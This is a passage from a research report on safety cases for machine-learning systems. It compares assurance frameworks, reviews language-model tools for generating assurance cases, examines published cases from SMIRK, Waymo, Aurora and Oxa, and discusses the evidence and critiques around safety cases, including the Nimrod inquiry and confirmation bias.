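| Block | Use in the saw's safety case |
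|---|---|
| Decomposition | Split the claim about the hand guard into one claim for each way it could fail |
| Substitution | Replace a claim about the saws on sale with a claim about an equivalent test saw |
| Concretion | Turn "rarely misses a hand" into "misses at most one hand in 1,000" |
| Calculation or proof | Work out the stopping distance from the hand's speed and the stopping time |
| Evidence incorporation | Connect the measurement report to the claim it supports |

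Each block also needs a side claim to justify the step. For the substitution, the engineers would have to show that the test saw has the same camera, software and brake as the saws on sale. The requirement is useful because the weak point of an argument is often a step that seemed too obvious to justify.

The templates cover safety requirements, hazard analysis, a safety monitor, a sensor that uses machine learning, and changes to the system over time. Bloomfield's team presented parts of them at two workshops, where people from the defence ministry, Dstl and outside organisations looked for defeaters (objections to the argument). The team then showed how answering such objections expands a case. For example, an objection that the hazard list is incomplete might lead to a new claim about who drew it up and what accident records they used.

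Bloomfield and colleagues compare two extremes of template. A template for a will needs only names and details because a lawyer has already done the thinking, while a word processor template handles the layout and leaves the thinking to the user. They wanted something in between, a structure with enough explanation for engineers to adapt it. That seems sensible for a technology this new, but it makes the templates hard to test, since two teams could adapt them differently and both claim to have followed them.

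Wagner and Carlan (2024) based *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* on years of work with makers of autonomous vehicles at their company, Edge Case Research. They also drew on practices from aviation safety management, American military hazard analysis, UL 4600 and the car industry's safety standards. The framework's top claim is that the "autonomous driver" is safe enough for its operational design domain. Three arguments support this claim: the organisation is fit to build and run the vehicle, the engineers designed and tested the vehicle rigorously, and the company deals properly with hazards that emerge in use.

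Crash data arrive too late to show a positive risk balance before launch, so Wagner and Carlan propose basing the decision to deploy on a "positive trust balance", which combines testing, engineering rigour, safety culture and a commitment to learn from operation. The company predicts the risk partly from early signs, such as how often the vehicle fails to perceive something, and later checks those predictions against crashes and near misses.

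This may be a reasonable way to decide on a first, limited deployment. But it only gives reasons to expect that the vehicle will be safe enough, and developers can't claim that it matches human drivers until crash data are available. Outsiders also can't repeat the extraction or tell how many companies used each step, because Wagner and Carlan published the first nine levels of the argument but not the client work behind it.

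### Mapping one framework onto another

The Safety Critical Systems Club's working group used a more transparent method. It derived its objectives largely from theory, at three levels: the computation, the architecture around it and the whole platform, such as a car. It then compared these objectives item by item with other frameworks and published the results, including the items that didn't match.

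The working group compared the club's objectives with the University of York's body of knowledge on autonomous systems, and all but four matched something in it. The four exceptions concern the software and computer hardware that run the learned model. York's guidance also covers regulations, ethics and the acceptance of risk, which the working group had deliberately left out. The group warns that a match only means that two items deal with the same topic, and that meeting one may not be enough to meet the other. It also compared the objectives with UL 4600, using a draft from October 2019, before the standard's first edition.

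The working group also compared its platform-level headings with those of six other frameworks, including ones from Waymo, Uber and the American road safety agency. One of its headings covered things outside the platform that have to interact with it, such as a control centre that sends new routes to a driverless bus. None of the six frameworks had an equivalent heading, but the group kept it because such things can affect safety.

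The American defence process grew out of existing standards and an earlier process from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. In the first of its three phases, developers describe the system and its mission, define the claims they will have to support and agree on how reviewers will accept the evidence. The second phase is a repeated cycle of assessing the system, fixing problems and checking the fixes until the responsible people accept the top claim. The third lasts as long as the system is in use and covers monitoring, incidents, updates and regular reassessment. Developers may have to return to an earlier phase after a serious finding.

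Kapusta and colleagues want one case to combine reviews that usually happen separately. Otherwise, a safety board might approve a robot's mechanical parts and security testers might approve its software without either noticing that a manipulated image could make the robot move dangerously. The process doesn't set an acceptable level of risk or prescribe methods of assessment. Its definition of harm includes damage to the mission, so "unacceptable risk" is broader here than in AMLAS.

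### Three frameworks side by side

The following table, this report's own synthesis, aligns the York process of Picardi and colleagues with the club's objectives and the defence process.

| Step | Picardi and colleagues | Safety Critical Systems Club | Kapusta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the system and its surroundings | Input from the wider project | Yes | Yes |
| Identify hazards | Input from the wider project | Yes | Yes, during assessments |
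| Set safety requirements or claims | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Check that the data are good enough | Yes | Yes | Only a description of data use |
| Explain the choice of model | Yes, in a development log | Yes | Yes, in the system documents |
| Test against the requirements or claims | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Check the model as part of the whole system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monitor the system in use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
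| Control updates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Investigate incidents | No separate step | Yes | Yes |
| Fill in a set argument pattern | Yes | No | No |
| Check supporting software and computer hardware | No separate step | Yes | No separate step |
| Obtain formal acceptance of the case | No separate step | Outside its scope | Yes |
| Compare with the system being replaced | Not required | Not required | Not required |

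Six steps appear in all three columns: setting requirements, explaining the model, testing, checking the whole system, monitoring and controlling updates. The total rises to eight if the two inputs to the York process are counted, and to nine if a description of the data is also accepted as a check. None of these choices is clearly wrong, which is a good reason to publish the whole table and not just the total.

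If the saw's manufacturer followed only the six shared steps, it would not separately check the training data, which is where someone would be most likely to notice that no picture shows a brown glove. It might also miss a fault in the saw's small processor, because only the club has a separate step for that. The shared steps are a reasonable place to start, but the manufacturer would do better to go through every row and justify each one it leaves out, because its engineers may forget the steps that only one framework contains.

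### Letting language models do the reading

Language models could make coding long safety cases much less work. But so far researchers have mostly used them for other work on assurance cases, a category that includes safety cases and also covers properties such as security. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) lists uses that include writing and assessing cases and looking for defeaters, but not extracting steps from finished cases.

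In *Explainable Compliance Detection with Multi-Hop Natural Language Inference on Assurance Case Structure* (2025), Ikhwantri and Marijan asked 13 models to turn each of 20 requirements into an assurance case five times, using a fixed format. In their summary of errors, 587 of 950 output files were faulty. Success rates for individual models ranged from 5% to 95%, and size did not reliably predict success. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters succeeded 68% of the time, while one with 72 billion succeeded only 16% of the time. Some models copied the blank template, and others left out the sub-claims or the evidence. These models are now old, and a success meant only that the file had the right structure.

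*An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that also had to find the evidence. Its language model repeatedly searched the technical documents for a wildfire monitoring product and produced 70 assurance cases for seven requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. These cases are about security, but like safety cases they consist of claims, arguments and evidence. Of the 356 pieces of evidence, 307 (86.2%) referred to a source document.

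Citing a document doesn't prove that it supports the claim, so the researchers trained a smaller model to judge whether one statement supports another. They used examples from the generated cases for training and records from an independent auditor for testing. The model's best result was 21 of 24 pairs correct (88%), but with so few pairs, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 96%. On a related test with 30 pairs, accuracy was 83% after training on cases built from the product's documents, compared with 70% after training on examples that a language model had written without those documents.

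The product's owner, who co-wrote the paper, then reviewed 60 of the judgements. The owner agreed with at most half of the judgements from any version of the checker, and with only 42% of those from the version that had scored 88%. Ikhwantri and colleagues don't explain this gap. The percentages suggest that the owner saw only 12 judgements from that version, so chance may explain part of the gap, but an engineer who disagrees with most of a checker's answers has little reason to rely on it.

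When a model extracts process steps from safety cases, the kind of mistake it makes matters as much as the number. If it misses one step in ten at random, the common steps will still stand out. But a model trained on many safety cases may report a data check where the document has none, because such checks are common, and this would make the cases look more alike than they are. Researchers could test for this by deleting a common step from some documents and seeing whether the model still reports it.

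### How much agreement is worth

Even perfect coding of the safety cases would show only what teams usually do. A step may be common because it prevents accidents, because a regulator asks for it, or because the teams copied the same template. All the teams may also have overlooked the same thing.

Copying is a real possibility because the field is small. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which sketches a case about deceptive behaviour in advanced AI, uses GSN and marks where a claim needs a separate argument for confidence. Richard Hawkins, who later co-wrote AMLAS, described such markers with colleagues in 2011, and the York process of 2020 uses them too. Edge Case Research helped develop UL 4600 before publishing a framework based partly on it. Carmen Cârlan, who co-wrote that framework, wrote or co-wrote at least five of the 112 papers in the CSIRO review, and Ibrahim Habli of York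 co-wrote at least four.

The search method probably made this worse, because authors tend to cite themselves and their colleagues. About two-thirds of the CSIRO review's 123 candidate papers came from following citations, and the nine seed papers included Adelard's templates and York's BIG argument.

A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the effect. If *n* papers come in groups of *m*, and *ρ* measures how similar the papers within a group are, they carry about as much information as

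*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent papers. With 112 papers in groups of four and a similarity of 0.5, both invented figures, the result is about 45. If every group simply repeated its own template, *ρ* would be 1 and the 112 papers would be worth 28.

Companies also remove confidential details before they publish a safety case, so a step that seems to be missing may have been in the original. Published examples are often illustrations that were never used to approve a real product, and they can include steps that would be too expensive in practice.

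To learn which steps make systems safer, researchers would need safety cases for both systems that later had accidents and systems that didn't. If both groups had checked their data equally well, the data check couldn't explain the difference in accidents, even if many frameworks recommend it.

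## Completed safety cases and certifications

Companies rarely publish a whole safety case, so the most complete public example for a machine learning component comes from a research project. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* presents the safety case and test results for SMIRK, an experimental emergency brake that detects pedestrians on country roads. Its Swedish developers, from research institutes and companies, also published the software and 185 gigabytes of pictures. SMIRK exists only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real car.

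### An emergency brake in a simulator

SMIRK's radar detects objects on a collision course. If the car would hit one within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera picture for a pedestrian. A second network, which the developers call a safety cage, then checks whether that part of the picture resembles the training data. If it differs too much, SMIRK ignores the detection. Otherwise the car brakes as hard as it can.

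The top claim is that the pedestrian detector meets its safety requirements within its operational design domain. The developers identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for something harmless. They reasoned that a driver can often compensate for a missed detection by braking, but can't counteract a sudden unnecessary stop. The detector is therefore allowed to miss pedestrians within 50 metres in up to 7% of pictures, but to make false detections within 80 metres in only 0.1%. The developers adapted these limits from earlier research on detecting pedestrians at crossings. The safety case doesn't compare the detector with any alternative.

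Under AMLAS, the developers had to test the detector on pictures they had not used to develop it, and the table shows why this matters.

| Within 80 metres | Developers' internal test | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 105,588 | 158,066 |
| False detections without the safety cage | 444 | 330 |
| False detections with the safety cage | 13 | 23 |
| Missed pedestrians without the safety cage | 173 | 210 |
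| Missed pedestrians with the safety cage | 193 | 2,972 |

Without the safety cage, the detector made too many false detections to meet its requirement. In the internal test, adding the cage fixed this and caused the detector to miss only 20 more pedestrians. On the verification pictures, the detector missed 14 times as many pedestrians with the cage as without it.

Adult men account for 92% of the extra misses. Counting pedestrians at all distances, the cage raised the share of men the detector missed from 0.08% to 3.8%, while the share of women it missed barely changed, from 0.11% to 0.13%. This gap appeared even though the developers had tried to avoid a gender bias by including more women in the pictures than Swedish statistics on fatal accidents would suggest. Perhaps one of the simulator's male figures looked unlike those in the training data.

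The detector still met the 7% limit, because that limit applies to all pedestrians together. It is less clear whether the detector met another requirement. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-picture sequences, but the results table uses a limit of 3%. With the safety cage, the verification result was 2.3%, which meets only the 3% limit.

The developers also tested the whole system in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians. SMIRK braked in all of them and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before impact. In the other, the car was travelling at 16 metres per second when a pedestrian 20 metres away was running towards it, and it had slowed only to 15.99 metres per second when it hit them. Such a small reduction is hard to explain, because the car would have had about 0.8 seconds to slow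 down even if the pedestrian was sprinting at 8 metres per second.

The project partners reviewed the requirements and the data plan in two formal inspections. The journal's peer reviewers examined the safety case, but no certifier did. Some companies were so worried about liability that the developers removed most of the record of who had contributed what.

The safety case doesn't show that SMIRK would work with a real camera and radar. Every simulated pedestrian had the same radar signature, and the objects SMIRK had to ignore were simple shapes such as cones and cylinders. With the safety cage, the detector also found only 78% of partly hidden pedestrians in the verification pictures.

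The natural comparison for a system like SMIRK is the same driver without it. Failing to detect pedestrians wouldn't make the car more dangerous unless drivers came to rely on SMIRK, but unnecessary braking would. A claim of equivalent safety would therefore depend mainly on how SMIRK responds to the many harmless things on a real road, which a simulator with a few simple shapes can't show.

### Waymo's robotaxis

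Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, has published the structure of its safety case but not the case itself. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues call *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023) "a methods paper, not a results paper". The safety case's top goal is "absence of unreasonable risk" across the whole taxi service, including remote assistance and roadside help.

Waymo uses a set of criteria to decide whether a new version of its system is ready, and the safety case has a claim for each criterion. Two sub-claims support it: that the criterion is reasonable, and that Waymo has credible evidence of meeting it. Waymo sets out the arguments in tables of ordinary prose instead of GSN diagrams, mainly to make them easier for its staff to use and maintain. Applied to the saw, one row might look like this:

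| Column in Waymo's table | Invented entry for the saw |
|---|---|
| Context | One saw model, used in indoor workshops |
| Argument | The share of hands missed is a reasonable measure of the detector's safety |
| Evidence | Link to the internal test report |
| Limitations and scope | The tests did not include hands reaching in from the far side |
| Counter-argument | Injury counts would be more direct, but they would take years to collect |

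Waymo added the last two columns to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to collect only evidence that supports a conclusion. In the counter-argument column, authors have to name an alternative and explain why they rejected it. This is useful but not quite the same as looking for defeaters. An author could give good reasons for rejecting injury counts without noticing that the chosen test would never detect a brown glove.

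At Waymo, in-house safety experts who didn't develop or run the evaluation methods write the safety case. The employees responsible for each method check that its description is accurate, and another employee looks for bias.

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria, two of which directly involve a human benchmark. For the first, Waymo simulates conflicts that other road users cause and compares its system with a reference model of driving behaviour. Waymo's own model, NIEON, represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict. The system gains points when it avoids collisions and injuries better than the model and loses points when it does worse, and each group of scenarios has a minimum score.

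For the second, Waymo predicts the number of collisions per million miles at each level of severity. It bases the predictions on real collisions and near misses, and on simulations of how they might have turned out. It then compares the predictions with a benchmark derived from human driving.

The NIEON model sets a higher standard than the average driver. But the first test covers only conflicts that somebody else starts, so it wouldn't detect a car that often pulls out in front of others. The collision prediction should include such cases. Neither comparison covers obstruction, so Waymo has a separate criterion for cars that stop where they shouldn't, get stranded or delay other vehicles.

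Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets, arguing that industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. No formula combines the twelve results. A safety board makes the final decision, and it can approve a new version for a limited number of miles or release it gradually. Without the targets and the results from the time of approval, outsiders can't check whether a version met the human benchmark before its release and can only look at its crash record afterwards.

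### Aurora's trucks

Aurora, an American company that develops self-driving trucks, has published more of its claims. The top one is that "Our Self-Driving Vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads", which Aurora supports with five principles. In slides from Aurora (2024), these principles lead to 460 claims:

| Principle | What it covers | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Proficient | Normal driving | 239 |
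| Fail-safe | Faults and failures | 45 |
| Continuously improving | Finding and correcting safety problems | 57 |
| Resilient | Foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events | 79 |
| Trustworthy | The company itself | 40 |

The numbers don't reveal how strong the argument is, because one claim about brakes may matter more than 20 about paperwork.

Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes how the company selects from these claims to make a separate safety case for each use. The case for a truck with a human operator on board needs claims about how the company trains operators and whether they can take control in time. Without an operator, those claims no longer apply, and the case needs claims that the truck can handle problems alone, for example by cleaning a dirty sensor, slowing down or finding a safe place to stop.

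The truck's planning software learns from expert human drivers but has to obey fixed rules, such as stopping at red lights. Engineers can check those rules more easily than a neural network, but the perception system that detects the lights also uses deep learning.

Aurora completed its safety case for driverless trucks on the route between Dallas and Houston and began regular deliveries without a driver in April 2025. *Aurora Begins Commercial Driverless Trucking in Texas*, published by Inside Unmanned Systems, reports that Aurora's trucks had driven just over 1,200 miles with nobody on board when the company announced the launch. That is about five one-way trips, far too few to estimate a crash rate, so the case had to rely on simulations, drives with operators on board and engineering analysis.

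Aurora made the launch decision itself. *Guiding the Industry*, published by Aurora, says the company used the safety case framework to validate that decision. The top claim doesn't compare the trucks' safety with any benchmark, so even if all 460 claims were true, they wouldn't necessarily show that the trucks are as safe as those with human drivers.

### Trains that don't exist yet

Railway engineers have started work on safety cases for obstacle detection before they have a train to test. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (Hunter, McDermid and Burton, 2024) introduces SACRED, a method for a hypothetical driverless light-rail train in Berlin that would use front-mounted cameras to detect obstacles on the track. Siemens Mobility, which supported the work, has also taken part in safe.trAIn, a German research project on driverless regional trains.

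SACRED has seven steps. Engineers use the initial idea to define the operating environment, identify hazards, work out how the train should respond, rank the hazards, plan for failures, compare the design with available technology and write a safe operating concept. The method draws heavily on SACE but puts more emphasis on checking whether the project is feasible before anyone spends much money.

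In the second step, the engineers classify hazards as physical or digital. If a branch lies across the rails, the damage it could do to the train is a physical hazard, while a digital hazard might be that the software mistakes the branch for a shadow. Hunter and colleagues leave a full account of this distinction to later work.

The third step could help support a claim of equivalent safety. Before automating a train driver's job, engineers may interview drivers and read past incident reports to learn how people deal with each hazard. A driver might say that she slows down when she sees children near a fence, even though no rule requires it. If the engineers don't record such habits, they may build an automated train that follows every rule but is less safe than one with a human driver.

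Hunter and colleagues also warn against judging machine learning by its average performance, and SMIRK's results for adult men show why. SACRED has no such results yet, and because the train is hypothetical, the paper can't show that it would be acceptably safe or match a human driver.

### Machinery and the first certified tractor

In 2025, Wolny and colleagues found no detailed example of a safety case for AI in machinery, although an earlier German research project, ExamAI, had recommended using safety cases. Manufacturers had general guidance, but Wolny and colleagues doubted that following it would guarantee a strong argument or one that a notified body would accept.

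One proposal was for a community of companies, researchers and other interested people to build a reference example. Members would choose one autonomous machine, write a safety case for it and collect objections and replies. They would also write several versions with the same evidence and conclusion but different structures, to see which version people found most convincing. Someone with a new method for testing neural networks could point to the exact claim it would support. As field data accumulated, the community could check the argument's assumptions and decide whether they justified selling more machines or reducing human supervision.

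An example safety case would be most useful if it contained real test results. Readers can see SMIRK's most interesting weakness only because its developers published results for each group of pedestrians, and would have missed it with only a diagram of claims.

In December 2026, a manufacturer obtained a certificate for a driverless terminal tractor that uses AI in a safety function. The tractor moves trailers around ports and logistics yards and runs software from Oxa, a company based in Oxford. Browning (2026) reports in *Oxa autonomous tractor secures EU certification for AI safety* that the German certification company TÜV SÜD assessed how the tractor detects obstacles and avoids collisions, as well as its cybersecurity. TÜV SÜD said publicly that this was the first machinery it had certified in which AI performs safety functions.

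TÜV SÜD carried out the assessment under the new Machinery Regulation, a few weeks before the regulation starts to apply. Oxa's chief executive, Paul Newman, told Browning that manufacturers will no longer be able to self-certify machinery that relies on machine learning for safety. That agrees with the broader reading of the regulation by Locherer and colleagues.

The tractor's certificate goes further than IFA's decision on the saw, which accepted the camera only as an assistance system. TÜV SÜD presumably didn't require proof that the software detects every obstacle, and a tractor is a different problem from a saw because it can slow down early and its maker can restrict where it drives. But Browning's report doesn't give the number of obstacles the tractor may miss, the tests it passed or any comparison with human drivers. The certificate therefore shows that one certifier will accept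 machine learning in a safety function, but not how well the next manufacturer's system has to perform.

The tractor uses a new platform called NexSys. Business Quarter's *British autonomous technology secures EU certification* (2026) describes the tractor as the first model to include it. Oxa says owners can also have NexSys fitted to existing vehicles. A vehicle with different brakes or differently placed sensors would need its own evidence, even with identical software.

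The first certified tractors will operate in a working port in Dubai. Someone still has to check that the port's heat, dust and traffic are within the conditions for which Oxa designed the tractor, because a European certificate doesn't establish that it is safe there.

### What a certificate attests

A product certificate means that an outside organisation examined a particular design and concluded that it met particular requirements. It doesn't guarantee that the product will never hurt anyone. It also doesn't automatically cover later versions of the software, so the maker and the certifier need a procedure for deciding which updates require a new assessment.

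Auditors can also assess a company's procedures for making safety cases. Waymo (2025) announced in November that TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme. The auditors read the company's policies on making claims, finding evidence and managing the case, and interviewed staff to check that they followed those policies. They concluded that the programme conformed to ISO 15026-2, an international standard on assurance, and to guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group.

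The audit makes it less likely that Waymo's safety case is just a document nobody uses. But it covered how Waymo manages and assesses the case, so it doesn't certify that the cars are safe. A company can follow good procedures and still set its collision target too high.

Much of the evidence behind such assessments stays private. EU law requires manufacturers to keep technical documentation for the authorities, but not to publish it. In Waymo's tables, the evidence column links to internal documents. Companies have some good reasons for secrecy, since test results can reveal trade secrets or show attackers where a system is weak. Still, a manufacturer could usually publish the operating conditions, acceptance limits and overall test results without revealing its design. Customers would then know what the certifier had accepted, and other manufacturers would have a baseline for comparison.

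### Equivalence, acceptable risk or conformity

Only Waymo's published method includes an explicit comparison with human driving, and even there it supports a broader claim about acceptable risk.

| System | Top claim | Comparator | Who reviewed it | What remains unproved in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIRK | The detector meets its safety requirements | None | Project partners and peer reviewers | Performance outside the simulator |
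| Waymo's taxis | No unreasonable risk | Attentive driver model and human collision benchmark | Waymo staff; TÜV SÜD for the procedures | Whether each version met its targets at approval |
| Aurora's trucks | Acceptably safe on public roads | None in the top claim | Aurora | Crash rate without a driver at launch |
| Berlin train (SACRED) | Acceptable safety of a hypothetical train | None yet | No certifier | Performance of any real train |
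| Oxa's tractor | Conformity with the Machinery Regulation | None reported | TÜV SÜD | Safety relative to a human driver |

Lee and colleagues divide risk-based arguments into two kinds, which helps explain how the other cases differ. A threshold-based argument compares the estimated risk with a limit. A guideline-based argument is that the system follows a recognised safety framework, and that no system that follows it poses an unacceptable risk.

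SMIRK's argument is closest to the threshold-based kind, but its thresholds apply to errors on images, and nobody has worked out how many injuries those errors would cause. The tractor's certificate lends itself to a guideline-based argument. The weak point of that argument is its second premise, because, as Wolny and colleagues object, the regulation doesn't justify it.

Manufacturers have little reason to claim equivalence if the law doesn't require it. American law on vehicle safety refers to unreasonable risk, and machinery covered by the Machinery Regulation must meet that regulation's requirements. A company that also claimed to match human drivers would have to measure how safe those drivers are and defend its choice of comparator, and it might be challenged on the claim in court after an accident.

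SMIRK's safety case doesn't compare it with a conventional system, but anyone with the same simulator could make that comparison, because SMIRK's software and test scenarios are public. They could run a conventional radar-based braking system through the same 25 encounters with pedestrians and the same tests with harmless objects. The results wouldn't show how either system performs on a real road.

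## Evidence on whether safety cases work

Regulators who ask for a safety case assume that a convincing one makes it more likely that the system is safe. How much more likely depends on how often people write convincing cases for unsafe systems. For example, if 90 of 100 new machines are acceptably safe, and reviewers accept the cases for all 90 and for 8 of the 10 unsafe ones, 92% of the accepted machines are safe, hardly better than the 90% before review. If reviewers accept only 2 of the unsafe ones, the share rises to 98%. Nobody seems to know the real figures for any industry. The available evidence comes from accident inquiries, interviews, workshops and a few small experiments.

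### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the independent inquiry and published its findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The Nimrod's original manufacturers were paid to write its safety case. The work took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts from the review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls that nobody at the aircraft's home base helped to write it, and very few people there knew it existed. The manufacturers handed it over for signature during a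 PowerPoint session. They had not properly dealt with 40% of the risks, including the fatal one.

The review found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People often offer long service as evidence that a conventional system is safe. Here it discouraged those involved from looking for a hazard that had been in the design for decades.

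Haddon-Cave listed a dozen common faults in military safety cases. Many cases were too long and obscure, or came from consultants who might never have seen the aircraft. Others described an old aircraft as originally designed and ignored its age. Lord Cullen, who had led the Piper Alpha inquiry, had heard similar complaints when he investigated a train collision at Ladbroke Grove in London. A former railway inspector told him that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

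Haddon-Cave still called safety cases invaluable. He recommended renaming them "risk cases" and having the armed services write them, with help from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of the Nimrod. That is plausible, but a competent hazard analysis without a safety case might have prevented it too.

One accident can show that an unsafe aircraft was approved, but not how often this happens. Inquiries start from accidents, so they rarely examine safety cases that prevented one, for example by persuading an engineer to move a hot pipe. Defence Equipment & Support, the defence ministry's procurement organisation, credits the review with far-reaching improvements in aviation safety. But the review also led to a new independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, so it would be hard to isolate the effect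 of better safety cases.

### What researchers have measured

In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases weak. All three work at the University of York, where GSN and AMLAS originated, so they had little reason to understate the evidence. They found almost no research on whether money spent on safety cases would do more good if spent on other safety work.

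In the main earlier study, a 2017 NASA report, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill identified seven claims that people make for assurance cases, for example that the cases organise information better than conventional methods do. But their evidence came from published literature, little of it systematic, and from what interviewees said about their own work. Habli and his colleagues describe reports of successful big projects as "little more than detailed anecdotes".

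They also sketch a better study, which would compare three ways of justifying aircraft software: a safety case in GSN, a detailed log of hazards, and the documents required by DO-178C, the usual standard for such software. Researchers would assess how well the engineers understood the software's part in causing hazards, then count software-related safety events over five years.

One hypothesis is that a more rigorous argument would make little difference to a conventional wheel-braking program but would reduce safety events in software that taxis an unmanned aircraft by itself. If so, safety cases would be most useful for unfamiliar systems, including many that use AI. Habli and his colleagues doubt that industry would pay for a study to test this hypothesis, and suggest observing real projects as a more practical start.

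The experiments so far have been narrower. In one, 16 bachelor's students tried to work out what safety standards required from either the text or diagrams. They did 17% better on average with the diagrams, but the difference was not statistically significant. In an earlier pilot, students understood the requirements about equally well either way and worked more efficiently from the text. Neither experiment tested whether the students could recognise a bad safety argument.

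*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) describes an experiment on whether the notation used in a safety case influences the structure of its argument. This is useful, but a well-structured argument can still be wrong, so a more direct test of whether safety cases work would give reviewers both sound and unsound cases and count how many of each they accepted.

Some researchers have tried to calculate confidence instead, by giving each claim a number and combining the numbers. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, found that these techniques lack controlled evidence and can give implausible results. One difficulty is that a diagram of the claims doesn't show whether the doubts about them are independent. Suppose a reviewer is 95% sure of each of 20 claims, all of which must be true.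 Confidence in the top claim is about 36% (0.95²⁰) if the doubts are independent, but 95% if they all come from one worry, such as whether the test laboratory is competent.

### What practitioners say

The German project ExamAI held a workshop on safety cases for AI in machinery, with participants from industry, accident insurers, workplace safety bodies and groups that write standards. Adler and Kläs presented their proposal to replace tables of safety measures with a safety case. They report that the discussion raised several practical problems besides the risk that auditors will disagree.

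The saw's manufacturer, the supplier of its camera and the workshop that uses it would all have to contribute to one safety case. The supplier might refuse to reveal how it trained the network, although the others would need to know this to find weaknesses in the argument. Very few people have a strong background in both safety engineering and data science. Published guidance can explain how an auditor should assess a case without specifying when to accept it.

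The project recommended experimental spaces where companies could try the approach, support for developing standards, and a change of culture in which safety engineers rely less on checklists and AI developers work more rigorously. Adler and Kläs had proposed safety cases themselves, and their account contains no vote or measurement. The workshop is therefore good evidence about obstacles, but not about whether safety cases reduce accidents.

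In a separate set of interviews, 19 practitioners described how they decide whether to trust an assurance case. The most common methods were peer review, looking for defeaters and comparing the case with a checklist. The practitioners preferred qualitative methods to numerical ones and complained about extra work, inadequate guidance and results that were open to interpretation.

### Confirmation bias

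Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. Her main objection, as Hawkins (2025) summarises it in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, is that they encourage confirmation bias. A team that sets out to show that a saw is safe will look for tests that the saw passes. The temptation to do this grows if the team starts the safety case after the design is finished, because finding a serious flaw would then mean an expensive redesign.

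Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the idea that people write safety cases only at the end of development, but they take the risk of confirmation bias seriously. Haddon-Cave saw the same problem and called many military safety cases "self-fulfilling prophesies". He also warned that the top goal of a GSN diagram states the desired answer from the start. Some diagrams he had seen were yards long, and he thought such complexity could give people false comfort.

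Engineers who fill in a checklist want their product to pass too. But prescriptive standards have an advantage, because the people who wrote the checklist usually did so before they knew about the product, and so had less reason to choose questions it could answer. However, a checklist can't cover hazards that its writers didn't imagine, and new technology tends to bring such hazards.

One reply to Leveson is independent review, which the nuclear industry already uses. It helps most when reviewers tend to miss different flaws. If two reviewers independently miss half the flaws each, a quarter go unnoticed, but that rises to half if they had the same training and miss the same ones. Bloomfield and Rushby's manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020) adds that external reviewers are usually involved only occasionally, and mostly towards the end.

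Hawkins therefore makes looking for problems part of writing the argument. After drafting each level, the writers look for challenges to it, decide how to answer them and make the necessary changes before continuing. Independent reviewers examine the result, and the operator keeps it up to date.

He also separates the argument about risk from the reasons for trusting that argument. In his insulin pump example, the main argument covers dangerously low blood sugar, dangerously high blood sugar and infection. He puts evidence about staff competence elsewhere so that it doesn't obscure the hazards. The example illustrates the method but doesn't test whether it works.

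Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's approach, makes the search for defeaters a documented part of the safety case, much like a hazard log. Waymo's column for counter-arguments has a similar purpose. Engineers can also write a countercase, which argues for the opposite of the top claim. In the saw example, the person writing the countercase would have to show that the saw is dangerous, which is a good reason to look for problems like the brown glove.

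The idea of including objections dates back at least to the 1950s, when the philosopher Stephen Toulmin gave "rebuttals" a place in his model of arguments. Safety case notations build on his work. The review criteria in the GSN standard, which *LLMs as Judges* describes, also call for reviewers to challenge weak arguments with defeaters. Assurance 2.0 mainly changes who has to look for objections and when.

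### Raising and resolving a defeater

A defeater can challenge a claim, the evidence for it or the reasoning between them. Gohar and Hunter (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard document for recording defeaters, because engineers now describe them inconsistently and reviewers find them hard to check. The following invented record concerns one claim about the test data for the saw's camera:

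| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The test pictures show gloves as often as people wear them in the workshops |
| Evidence | 5% of hands in the pictures wear gloves, the same share that the photographer counted in three workshops |
| Defeater | The photographer visited in July, and people may wear gloves more often in winter |
| Investigation | Return to the same workshops in January and count again |
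| Finding | 30% of hands wear gloves |
| Resolution | Correct the claim, add more pictures of gloved hands and recalculate the failure rate |

Until someone answers the defeater, the engineers can't rely on the claim or on any claim that depends on it. If they had measured a 5% failure rate again in January, the objection would have failed and the original claim would have had more support than before. But the objection was right because, as in the earlier example of the cold workshop, the failure rate in winter is more than four times what the test suggested.

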